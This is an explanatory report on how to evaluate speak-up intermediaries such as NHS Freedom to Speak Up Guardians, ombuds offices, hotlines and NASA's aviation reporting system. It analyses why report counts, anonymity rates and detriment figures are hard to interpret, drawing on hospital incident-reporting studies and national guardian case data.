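# Measuring whether speak-up intermediaries improve safety and protect the people who report

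## What speak-up intermediaries do and what a report count contains

A speak-up intermediary is a person or office outside the line of management that receives concerns from staff and helps get them answered. Hospitals, airlines, railways and nuclear plants have used them, and many ordinary companies use them too. People who do the work often see a hazard before their managers do, and an intermediary gives them another way to report it when their manager is the problem or has told them to drop the subject.

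Organisations set up speak-up intermediaries to get hazards fixed and to protect the people who report them from harm. British and Australian sources use the word "detriment" for harm done to someone for speaking up, which ranges from dismissal to being left out of the team. US sources call it "retaliation". An organisation can achieve one aim without the other. A hospital might repair a faulty ventilator but move the nurse who complained about it onto night shifts, or it might treat her well but leave the ventilator unrepaired. Evidence that reporters are safe therefore doesn't show that patients are, and most of the figures that intermediaries collect are only indirect evidence of either.

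### Guardians, ombuds offices and third-party channels

A guardian supports the person who reports and presses the organisation to respond. The English health service has more than 1,500 of them, called Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. The National Guardian's Office trained and led them until it closed in June 2026. According to its last annual report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), guardians make sure that people who speak up are thanked, get a timely response and hear what came of their concern. They also try to remove whatever keeps other staff quiet. Guardians do not investigate whether the concern is true. CQC (2024), the inspectorate for English health care, explicitly tells this to its own staff, who also have a guardian. Other people investigate, so what a guardian knows about the result depends on what the investigators report back.

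An ombuds office is neutral, advises staff in confidence and helps them settle problems informally. The International Ombuds Association is revising its professional standards, but the core rules have not changed (IOA, 2026). An ombuds does not advocate for anyone or conduct formal investigations, and takes up an individual's problem only with that person's permission or in a way that hides who raised it. Telling the ombuds does not count as giving the employer formal notice of a complaint. The existing standards also forbid permanent records of confidential information, which protects the people who use the office but leaves evaluators with very little data.

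Third-party reporting channels are run from outside the organisation. The usual kind is a commercial hotline. An employee phones or fills in a web form, and the provider passes the report to the company, which investigates it. ASIC (2025), the Australian corporate regulator, questioned 134 companies and found that about 82% used an outside provider to receive disclosures.

US aviation has a much older version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to hear about near misses but could also punish the pilots who had them, and it saw that pilots would not trust a system it ran. In 1976 it gave the job to NASA, a research agency with no enforcement role, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are handled. Two analysts read each report within five working days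 and decide how much further work it needs. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. They merge multiple reports of one event into a single record, return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroy the original. The reports they select for full analysis go into a public database with identifying details removed. If a report describes a live hazard, the staff alert whoever could fix it, because NASA has no authority to do so.

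People often confuse confidential and anonymous reports. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and withholds the name from others, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it. NASA's reports start out confidential and become anonymous when NASA returns the strip. Under NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection*, a case that begins anonymously stays anonymous in the data even if the worker later gives a name, because the first choice may have been a sign of fear.

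An intermediary that knows who reported can check for detriment by asking a year later whether that person still has the job. If it received an anonymous web report, it may be able to exchange messages with the person who sent it, but it cannot look up what happened to them.

### The five usual measures

Five figures recur in this field: case volume, the anonymity rate, reported detriment, staff trust surveys and concerns resolved. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call from a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, lists all five among the things AI developers should publish.

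Case volume is the number of concerns the intermediary logged in a period, as reported by the intermediary or by the organisation on its behalf. Programmes count cases differently. NASA combines several reports into one record, while English guardians sometimes open a second case if a worker suffers for having raised the first. The Australian companies judged that, on average, only about 39% of the disclosures reaching their whistleblower channels qualified for protection under whistleblower law. Comparing totals between programmes is therefore unreliable. ASIC's companies had a median of 0.22 disclosures per 100 employees, while NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a large hotline provider, gives a median of 1.65 across 4,052 organisations. ASIC warns that its figures and the vendors' are not directly comparable.

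The anonymity rate, which comes from the same log, is the share of cases in which the reporter would not give the intermediary a name. A high rate may reflect how people report rather than fear. NAVEX finds that people who report by web form are more likely to stay anonymous, and employees have been moving from phone to web for several years. An organisation's rate could therefore rise because a better website led more people to report online.

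Reported detriment is the number of people who tell the intermediary that they have suffered for speaking up. NHS England asks guardians to go by the worker's own perception and to include detriment such as unfavourable shifts or a missed promotion. Fear of detriment does not count, but workers do not have to prove that detriment occurred. *Your Questions Answered* (2024), from the National Guardian's Office, explains that the office chose the word "indicated" so that nobody would think a tribunal had to rule first.

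Even with that generous definition, the figure can be far too low. In ASIC's data, about 3% of qualifying disclosures alleged mistreatment of a whistleblower. In ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), which covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The two percentages have different denominators and come from different populations, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything. Still, someone who has been punished for using a channel has little reason to use it again. Timing makes the undercount worse, because NAVEX's median case closes in 28 days, while ECI's earlier research found that retaliation generally lasts a year or more.

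Staff trust surveys measure whether people across the whole workforce, including those who have never reported anything, feel safe raising a concern and think anyone would act on it. The employer or a national body runs them, so they are the only one of the five measures that does not depend on people coming to the intermediary. Their main weakness is that they rely on hypothetical questions, and people may not do what they say they would. Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024), from a company that sells ethics assessments, found that 93% of employees said they would report misconduct, but only 50% of those who had seen misconduct reported it. Of the companies ASIC studied, 58% had not sought any feedback from staff on these matters in the previous year.

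"Concerns resolved" is the least clearly defined of these measures. It can mean cases closed, hazards removed, or the substantiation rate, which is the share of closed cases where an investigation found the concern at least partly correct. NAVEX's median substantiation rate is 44%, while the companies in ASIC's data averaged 24% of the qualifying disclosures they investigated. The information comes from whoever handled the concern, often the organisation it was about. An English guardian closes a case once the worker has heard the outcome, whatever it was, and NHS England's national collection has no field for resolution.

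### What makes up a report count

Case volume is the easiest of these figures to get, and people lean on it hardest. National Guardian's Office guidance told guardians that their records provide "a measure of the speaking up culture" in the organisation. Whether they do depends on what goes into the number:

reports = problems × share noticed × willingness to report × channel share

Problems are the hazards or wrongs that exist in the period. The share noticed is the fraction of these problems that someone on the staff notices. Willingness to report is the share of people who, having noticed a problem, raise it with anyone. Channel share is the fraction of raised concerns that go to the intermediary rather than to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that exactly one person notices each noticed problem.

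In a hypothetical year with 200 problems, staff notice half of them, raise 20% of those they notice, and bring half of what they raise to the intermediary. That gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 reports. The next year the intermediary logs 20 reports. Here are three ways the count could have doubled.

| | Problems | Noticed | Raised with anyone | Reports to the intermediary | Noticed, never raised |
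|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Willingness doubles to 40% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Problems double | 400 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 160 |
| Staff stop trusting managers; channel share goes to 100% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

If willingness has doubled, that is good news. Amy Edmondson found a similar effect in the 1990s, when better-led hospital units recorded more drug errors. If problems have doubled, things are much worse, and staff now know about 160 of them that they haven't reported. The last row is mixed. Staff have given up on their managers, which is bad, but they use the intermediary instead, so the organisation hears about exactly as many problems as before. Training or better instruments could also double the share of problems noticed, and the intermediary's log looks the same in all four cases.

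Surveys give rough values for the middle of the formula, but these vary widely. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees in May 2024. In the past year, 23% had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour, 43% of those reported it, and half of the reporters went to their manager first. That is about 99 reporters per 1,000 employees, about 50 of whom went first to someone other than their manager. Ethisphere's figures (15% witnessed misconduct, half of them reported it) give 75 per 1,000. ECI's give roughly 470, because 65% of its respondents had observed misconduct and 72% of those said they had reported it. ECI built its measure from 26 specific types of misconduct, which may partly explain its higher figure.

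NAVEX's median is 16 or 17 reports per 1,000 employees. Compared with those surveys, this suggests that formal channels receive between 4% and 22% of the concerns staff raise. The comparison is crude because the populations differ and one employee can file several reports. But if the share is that small, a modest change in where people take their concerns could double a hotline's count even if nothing else changed.

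ASIC's data contain a likely example. Companies with a dedicated web page for reporting had a median of 0.32 disclosures per 100 employees, against 0.05 for companies without one, and the difference held in every size band. ASIC takes this as a reason for companies to build such a page, so that they do not miss disclosures. A page might bring out concerns that people would otherwise have kept to themselves, or it might collect concerns that they would otherwise have taken to a supervisor. The disclosure rate does not distinguish between the two. Companies that build such pages probably differ in other ways too.

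A falling count is no easier to interpret. If the ten reports drop to five, the organisation may have halved its problems or frightened half its reporters into silence. The channel share may instead have halved, in which case it matters a great deal whether the concerns went to managers whom staff have come to trust or to a journalist. ASIC gives similar explanations for the 22% of its companies that received no disclosures. Six of those companies had more than 2,500 employees.

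Report counts can fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Reports to NASA dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's aircraft fleet. A count can also fall because fewer organisations are included. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* limits the 2026/27 national collection of guardian data to hospital and other health service trusts and the boards that plan local care. Primary care and independent providers are left out for that year, which will by itself lower any national total.

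A count can stay steady while conditions change. If the number of problems doubles and willingness to report them halves, the formula still gives 10. The National Guardian's Office interpreted a flat half-year count as a sign of "continued willingness among workers to raise concerns". In the same annual report, staff-survey confidence in speaking up was at a five-year low.

Telling these explanations apart takes data from outside the channel. Measuring whether problems have increased requires counting them in ways that don't rely on staff to come forward, such as inspections, audits, automatic monitoring or accident records. NASA says its own database cannot be used for this because voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe. The best way to measure willingness to report and the channel's share of reports is an anonymous survey of all staff about what they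 did in the past year, not what they intend to do. It should ask whether they saw a problem, whether they told anyone and whom they told first. In the first of the three scenarios, the survey would show more people telling someone, while inspections would find no increase in problems. In the second, inspections would find more problems. In the third, both sets of results would hold steady, except that staff would no longer say they told a manager first.

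The prior-warning rate measures willingness to speak up almost directly. It is the share of discovered incidents, however they came to light, that a staff member had already raised as a concern. In the worked example, it should be about 10% in the base year, because staff notice half of the problems and raise a fifth of those they notice. The rate would rise to 20% if willingness doubled, but would stay at 10% if problems doubled or if staff only switched channels. It therefore can't distinguish an increase in problems from a switch in channels. Calculating it also requires someone to match each incident against earlier concerns, including those raised only with a manager.

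### Outputs, outcomes and targets

Suppose a nurse tells a guardian that an infusion pump gives wrong doses. The guardian logs the concern, thanks her, takes it to the equipment manager, brings back an answer and closes the case. The handled case is an output, a completed piece of the intermediary's work. The outcome for the reporter is what happens to the nurse's shifts, appraisal and standing with colleagues over the following year. The outcome for safety is whether the pump still gives wrong doses, and ultimately whether fewer patients are harmed.

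By the end of 2023, NASA's aviation reporting system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. Both figures measure output. In response to one 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that nobody would mistake a stretch of pavement for an active area. That promise is a step closer to safety because someone agreed to change something. Finding out whether fewer aircraft then strayed onto that pavement would require records other than voluntary reports.

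Because outputs are easy to count, managers and regulators will be tempted to set targets for them, and each of the usual counts is easy to move towards its target. An office that needs more cases can log every casual question as a case, or split one concern into three. If it needs fewer, managers can ask staff to "sort it out locally" first. The number of anonymous reports falls to zero if the organisation removes the anonymous option, and resolution figures improve if investigators close cases early. A hospital can report less detriment by asking for proof of it, which the "indicated" wording was meant to prevent. This can all happen without bad faith. A guardian who has to decide whether a chat in a corridor was a case will be more inclined to count it if the board wants more cases than if it wants fewer.

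Safety data that people outside the channel collect are harder to distort in this way, but in most workplaces serious accidents are too rare for one year's figure to mean much.

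## Hospital error reports and the quality of care

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, found that better-led hospital units recorded more drug errors, though she had expected fewer. Her finding is a major source of the belief that a high report count is a good sign.

### Eight hospital units

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight randomly selected units from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators who worked independently of her looked for drug errors on each unit. They read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 per 1,000 patient days on one unit to 23.7 on another. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses,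 doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors. The rank correlation across the eight units was 0.74, where 1 would mean the units came in the same order on both measures and 0 would mean no relation. Staff ratings of the manager's direction setting, of relationships on the unit and of the unit's performance had almost the same correlation with detected errors.

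The association grew slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness, so sicker patients in the better managers' units probably don't explain it. She concluded that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors staff make and on how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

The way the investigators found each error gives some support to the idea that well-led units reported more errors rather than made more. Chart review can reveal errors that nobody reported, so it should have shown more errors in well-led units if they really made more. But for errors that also turned up in chart review, the correlation with coaching was only 0.31, against 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which people have little reason to hide, were not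 related to leadership.

Edmondson then had a second researcher observe and interview staff on each unit without seeing the error counts or the questionnaires. His ranking of the units by openness about mistakes closely matched their error rates, except for one unit. On the most authoritarian unit, one nurse recalled that after she injured a patient, her manager's reaction left her feeling "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

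With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.9, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The questionnaire's measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with detected errors (0.55) than leadership did, and it missed Edmondson's threshold for significance. Her explanation is plausible because several pieces of evidence support it, though none is strong alone. She wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably with detected errors". She speculated that open units make fewer errors, but did not claim to have shown that they were safer.

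### England's national reporting data

A study in England covered far more hospitals. In 2003 the country's health service set up the National Reporting and Learning System, a database of incidents that harmed a patient or could have. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, analysed 18 months of reports from all of England's acute hospitals. Hospitals that reported more had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims against them. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff were reporting more problems of other kinds.

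However, reporting rates had no apparent relation to hospitals' death rates or to data from other safety reporting systems. The rates did agree with measures of attitudes and procedures, but those do not directly show what happens to patients.

The national system was young then, and low reporting might have hidden a link with outcomes. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, had a much larger dataset of 5.9 million reports from 148 acute trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. They compared trusts using the 399,751 reports for 2011, a median of 5.87 per 100 admissions. They expected trusts with lower mortality, more satisfied patients and fewer negligence claims to report more.

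The table gives their results, adjusted for the trusts' other characteristics. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if none existed.

| Measure of the trust | All incident reports | Reports of harm only |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths relative to the number expected | No clear association (p = 0.72) | No clear association (p = 0.61) |
| Patients' rating of their care | No clear association (p = 0.27) | No clear association (p = 0.14) |
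| Negligence claims per bed | No clear association (p = 0.49) | More claims, more reports (p = 0.01) |
| Doctors per bed | No clear association (p = 0.08) | More doctors, fewer reports (p = 0.03) |

In Howell and colleagues' data, trusts with more reports had fewer claims, but the association was not statistically significant, with or without adjustment, although their abstract says it was. The only significant result for claims ran in the opposite direction, with trusts that had more claims per bed reporting more harm. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report an injury when they expect the patient to sue. A trust that injures more patients would also have more claims and more reports of harm.

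Reporting rates were weakly correlated with staff's views of their trust. Trusts tended to have higher rates if their staff said that the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23), gave feedback on changes (0.20) or kept reports confidential (0.17). They tended to have lower rates if staff said that the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts ranked.

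Reporting could still be related to safety even though it has no link with mortality. A bad hospital with twice the errors of a good one will log just as many reports if its staff are half as likely to report each one. HSJ's *Revealed*, a story in a trade journal for health service managers, describes a CQC finding that staff at trusts rated inadequate were more likely to witness harmful errors and less likely to report them. Mortality is also a crude measure of safety, as Howell and colleagues acknowledge, because it is only weakly related to the number of avoidable deaths.

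Reports also miss a lot of harm. Howell and colleagues cite a review of case notes which found that the English system picked up only 5% of errors that harmed patients. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had captured harm events that the office had already identified. According to its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, half were missing from the hospitals' incident reporting and other surveillance systems. The trade news site TechTarget puts the missing share at 49% for October 2018, compared with 86% in the office's 2012 report. If a hospital went from capturing 14% of its harm events to capturing 51%, its count would rise 3.6 times with no change in harm.

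A hospital can have no reports of adverse events even when many have occurred. Researchers identified 214 adverse events related to nursing care at a hospital in Valencia and found none of them in the official registry, according to *Nurses’ Perception of Patient Safety Culture in a Referral Hospital*.

The count also depends on which staff tend to report. Fukami, Uemura and Nagao (2020), in *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency*, found that only about 8% of 43,775 reports at a Japanese university hospital came from doctors. Persuading doctors to report more would raise the total even if the number of errors stayed the same. The English database could not have reliably shown such a shift, because only 16% of its records gave the reporter's job.

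### Newer studies of openness and harm

The most encouraging English result since then uses the national staff survey instead of report counts. *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates* (Toffolutti and Stuckler, 2019) measured openness at 137 acute trusts between 2012 and 2014. A one-point increase in the standardised openness score was associated with a 6.48% lower mortality rate, after adjustment for the hospitals' operating capacity. Toffolutti and Stuckler conclude that openness has improved care, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish that, because competent management could make staff more open and also keep more patients alive.

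Few studies link openness to measured harm. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for quantitative studies that compared psychological safety, roughly the belief that one can speak up without being punished, with objective patient outcomes, and found nine that qualified. In *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2024) used survey answers from 14,943 health workers, a much larger sample than in the 1996 study. Psychological safety was associated with safety improvement, and the link was stronger where staff tended to treat problems as something to solve together. This suggests that speaking up does more good where colleagues are ready to act on what they hear, although the evidence comes from surveys, not counts of injured patients.

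Other studies, unlike Edmondson's, have found fewer reports where the culture is better. *The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events among hospitals* found that Saudi hospitals with better scores for open communication reported fewer sentinel events, the most serious kind (a correlation of −0.23). This may be because staff find it harder to leave a very serious event unreported than a near miss, so the number of reports follows actual harm more closely.

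Something similar can happen with individuals. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had reported more than 21 events were less likely to rate the safety culture favorably than nurses who had reported none. People who work among many hazards have more to report, and the same hazards give them reason to rate their workplace lower.

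### Whether raising the count would improve care

These studies compared hospitals, units or people as they were. None tried to increase reporting and then checked whether fewer patients were harmed. If good nurse managers produce both more reports and better care, a hospital that increases reporting without improving its managers may add paperwork but not improve care.

Hospitals also have to act on the reports they receive. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* adds that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they did capture, and made safety improvements after even fewer. A hospital can have a high count of reports because staff report the same faulty pump every month and no one fixes it. To test convincingly whether reporting reduces harm, researchers would encourage reporting on randomly chosen units, leave the others alone, and use chart review to measure harm on both.

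### How English authorities interpret reporting rates

Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety. Three months later the government published the Department of Health's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016), which ranked 230 trust entries on openness, using the staff survey and the national reporting data. It rated 18 as outstanding, 102 as good, 78 as raising significant concerns and 32 as having a poor reporting culture. *Learning from mistakes*, a critique published in response, welcomed the attention to learning but called the league misleading.

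The health minister Philip Dunne (2017) said in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, that the national system encouraged "consistent, high reporting" and that CQC treated low rates as a potential concern. Official statisticians are now more cautious. England has moved to a new database, and NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) gives rates for acute trusts from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. It says that a high rate "may represent a more open culture" and warns readers not to assume that a high rate means an unsafe trust or that a low rate means a safe one.

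NHS England still says the national total is growing each year probably because recording culture is improving. That may well be right, but if officials attribute every rise to better culture, they can never use the count to detect that care has got worse.

Changes in the number of recorded incidents can be hard to interpret, as they were when the NHS changed its database. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages under the old and new systems. Recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 to 1,273 a month, an increase of 128%, while recorded incidents with no harm rose by 3%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. The possible causes it lists include less accurate coding by staff new to the system and the loss of a step in which hospitals checked the degree of harm before uploading their data.

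An inspector can still reasonably ask questions when reporting is low. To measure culture itself, some analysts have used the staff survey instead, as the Nuffield Trust does in *Safety culture in the NHS*.

### Routine error reports and concerns taken to an intermediary

Most error reports take little courage to file. In the first quarter of 2026, about 94% of incidents in England with a recorded degree of harm involved low or no physical harm to the patient. Apart from "none of the above", the safety problems that staff selected most often were pressure ulcers, falls and self-harm. A nurse who records a fall is doing a normal part of her job, but someone who goes to a guardian may be accusing a colleague, or may already have told a manager and seen nothing change.

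Many error reports therefore suggest that staff use the ordinary channel, whereas many cases at an intermediary may mean that staff have stopped trusting that channel. The counts also differ greatly in size. Staff across England recorded 804,069 patient safety incidents in those three months. If an intermediary logs 40 concerns a year, chance alone can move its total by a dozen or so.

Staff can file many error reports and still be afraid to speak up. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, 39.71% of respondents to the 2025 staff survey did not say they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them.

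The 2016 league had the same weakness. Using data for 2015/16, the Department of Health ranked the Countess of Chester Hospital 116th, in the "good" band. During 2015 and 2016, consultants there warned managers about a series of unexplained deaths and collapses among newborn babies, but the hospital did not call in the police until 2017.

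## Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in the English health service

England had no national network of guardians when consultants at the Countess of Chester first warned their managers in 2015. The role grew out of an earlier scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. A public inquiry into care there found that managers had often ignored staff who raised concerns, and that colleagues had mistreated those staff. The government then asked Sir Robert Francis, who had chaired the inquiry, to examine how the whole health service treated people who speak up. His 2015 review proposed a guardian in every trust, and from October 2016 the government required trusts to appoint one.

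*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) lists three aims for the role: to prevent staff from being victimised for raising concerns, to make speaking up a routine part of running a trust, and to help the health service learn from the concerns raised. Francis wanted trusts to adapt the role to their own circumstances. Trusts had to pay for it themselves. The National Guardian's Office opened in April 2016 with a budget of £950,000 a year. It trained guardians and collected figures from them, but had no regulatory powers over trusts.

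### Nine years of case data

Guardians sent case counts to the National Guardian's Office every quarter. These counts are the fullest public data on any speak-up intermediary. The table uses the final version of the office's series, *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*.

| Year (April to March) | Cases | Anonymous | Patient safety or quality | Detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
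| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 28.8% | 4.6% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
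| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The last column is the share of people giving feedback who said they would speak up again. The other percentages are shares of all cases, and one case can fall under several headings.

### Why the number of cases grew

Cases brought to guardians rose more than fivefold in seven years. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2024* (2025) attributes the 2024/25 increase to guardians fostering trust and breaking down barriers. That may be part of the reason, but the network also grew, from about 200 guardians in 2017 to 1,519 working with 820 organisations in March 2026. The case figures covered only trusts for the first two years, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data*, and other organisations joined later.

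But the newer organisations add few cases to the total. In March 2026 only 417 of the guardians worked in trusts, but trusts logged 33,609 of the 37,770 cases in 2025/26, or about 81 per guardian. The other 1,102 guardians averaged fewer than four cases each. Trusts also account for 83% of the increase in cases since 2022/23, so most of the growth came from organisations that already had guardians.

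Those guardians may have had more time. The National Guardian's Office noted when it published its 2024/25 data that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. Jones and colleagues' study suggests this could make a large difference to the count.

Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, 64 from acute trusts and 23 from mental health trusts. They then spent three months in each of six trusts, where they interviewed 109 people and watched guardians at work for about 240 hours. The time trusts allotted to the role ranged from none to a full-time post. Some guardians had no budget and no private room. One resigned after experiences that included having to discuss a worker's concern outside in the rain.

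Several guardians who were short of time deliberately kept a low profile. One, who had no hours set aside for the role, had made "no effort to advertise" because there would be no time to deal with the concerns raised. A low count of concerns at that trust reflects the guardian's lack of time, so it is almost useless as evidence about the staff.

Outreach can increase the number of concerns reported. Another guardian realised that the hospital's porters were missing emails about speaking up because they had no access to computers. The guardian made a one-page poster, several porters came forward, and the trust changed the service. The National Guardian's Office describes a similar case in Wolverhampton, where a trust recruited 16 staff as "champions" to help colleagues reach the guardian. The champion for estates and facilities brought out previously unseen concerns among porters.

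Guardians also differed in how they counted cases. Under national guidance, they were supposed to record every case and to count each person separately, even if several people raised the same issue. Most guardians in the study did not follow the second rule, because they thought it would inflate the numbers. One had heard the same concern from 10 to 12 people and logged one case. Some guardians recorded every email and chance meeting in a corridor, while others left out anything they passed on to another department.

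If 12 nurses complain to their guardian about the same rota, a guardian who follows the guidance logs 12 cases, one who counts issues rather than people logs a single case, and one who refers the nurses to human resources may log none. Their trusts would report very different numbers even though the staff had behaved in the same way.

Jones and colleagues say that comparisons of guardians' effectiveness are meaningful only if they account for how each trust set up the role. A full-time guardian with 150 cases handles the same number per working day as a guardian with 30 cases who works one day a week. Ranking the two trusts by case volume would mostly reflect how much each spends on guardians. They warn of the worse mistake of treating the effects of an underfunded guardian as evidence that the workforce has a poor speaking-up culture.

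Among other aims, Jones and colleagues wanted to compare how effective different kinds of guardian were, but they later called such comparisons moot. They described the conditions in which the role seemed to work best, which included an early strategy that senior people agreed on, frequent review, and enough time and money. They recommended a full-time post with its own budget, psychological support for the guardian, and a standard national system for reporting concerns.

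The study's researchers interviewed 34% of the 255 guardians they approached, and the six case-study trusts had volunteered, so the people who took part may have had a higher opinion of the role than those who did not. The study also did not measure whether patients became safer.

Practice has probably become more uniform since the fieldwork, which began in 2018. The National Guardian's Office changed its guidance because of the findings, according to NIHR, the public body that funded the research. The office's *Updated Recording Cases and Reporting Data Guidance* (2024) revised the rules again from April 2024. If guardians who used to leave out minor concerns began to log them, recorded cases would have risen without anyone speaking up more often. Nobody has estimated how much of the growth this explains.

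The 1% fall in 2025/26 is too small to interpret. A new records system came into use in April 2025, at the start of that year. In July the office learned that it would probably close, and over the year it removed 304 guardians from its register because they had left the role or had not kept up their training.

### What people bring to guardians

Fewer than one in five cases brought to guardians now involves patient safety, although Francis treated speaking up as a patient safety issue and many of the guardians in Jones and colleagues' study thought of patient safety as their real job. The number of patient safety cases nearly tripled, from 2,266 in 2017/18 to 6,618 in 2025/26, but other concerns grew much faster.

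Changes in the categories do not explain patient safety's falling share of cases. The series for worker safety or wellbeing starts in 2021/22, and the National Guardian's Office added a category for "other inappropriate attitudes or behaviours" in April 2022. By then the patient safety share had dropped from 32.0% to below 19%, and it has changed little since. Most of the drop happened between 2018/19 and 2021/22, when patient safety cases rose by 9% and total cases rose by 66%.

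The patient safety share of cases may have fallen because staff discovered that guardians would help with bullying and other problems at work. Changes in what guardians recorded could also have lowered it. One guardian told Jones and colleagues that minor matters such as car parking did not go into the national return, because they would count the same as a danger to patients. As guardians began to record such matters, the share would have fallen even if staff raised just as many safety concerns as before.

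The bullying figures, by contrast, reflect the introduction of a new category. Bullying and harassment cases fell from 6,471 to 5,491 in 2022/23, although total cases rose by 24%. Guardians could choose "other inappropriate attitudes or behaviours" for the first time that year, and they recorded 7,608 cases under it. The fall in bullying cases is therefore not good evidence that bullying declined.

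Guardians record a concern as a patient safety case if the worker believes there is a risk to patients, without waiting for an investigation to confirm it. In the first three months of 2026 they logged 1,701 of these cases, about one for every 470 patient safety incidents that staff recorded through routine reporting.

A few such cases could still matter a lot if they lead someone to a serious problem. One guardian described watching for bullying complaints from a usually quiet department. When one came in, the guardian checked the department's incident reports, patient complaints and staff turnover, and signs of trouble could trigger a review led by the chief executive. Many others told Jones and colleagues that they had no time for this kind of work. The national data do not show how often guardians make such checks, or whether anyone fixed the problem. GSL provides guardians commercially,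 and its *Turning data into intelligence* points out that no national data cover what happens to concerns that a guardian does not escalate, which it says are a large part of the workload.

The share of anonymous cases fell until 2022/23 and then rose again. The number of anonymous cases rose from 2,366 that year to 4,665 in 2025/26. The share of cases in which the guardian did not know the worker's profession also rose, from 6.3% to 9.1%. These increases could reflect growing fear, which would fit the survey results below, or just more use of online forms. The figures cannot separate these explanations because they do not record how the worker made contact.

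### What the detriment figure measures

In the foreword to the 2024/25 annual report, the health minister Zubir Ahmed wrote that the percentage of people reporting detriment was "low and stable" although cases had risen. He called this "particularly encouraging" and said it suggested progress. Whether it does depends on what guardians record and when they record it.

Guardians record detriment when a worker reports it to them. The National Guardian's Office told guardians to treat detriment that follows an earlier concern as a new case, and NHS England has kept that rule. If a nurse raises a concern in May and loses a promotion because of it in November, the May case stays in the figures as a case without detriment. The lost promotion is counted only if the nurse goes back to the guardian, and the national totals don't link the two cases.

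Detriment cases also include people who first spoke up to someone else, such as a manager, and came to the guardian only after they had suffered for it. The 2.9% is therefore the share of a year's cases in which someone described being punished. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of people who suffered after going to a guardian.

The difference between the recorded and true rates of harm can be very large. If 1,000 people raise concerns, 200 of them suffer for it, and 30 of those 200 return to tell the guardian, the guardian will have logged 1,030 cases, of which 30, or 2.9%, involve detriment. The true rate of harm is 20%. The guardian would record the same 2.9% if only 30 people had suffered and all of them had returned, but the true rate would then be 3%.

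The rate was not stable either, falling from 4.0% to 2.9% in the year the minister was describing. The number of detriment cases fell from 1,285 to 1,106, while the total number of cases rose by almost 6,000. If guardians had recorded as many detriment cases as the year before, the rate would still have dropped to 3.4%, so more than half of the fall came from the growth in other cases.

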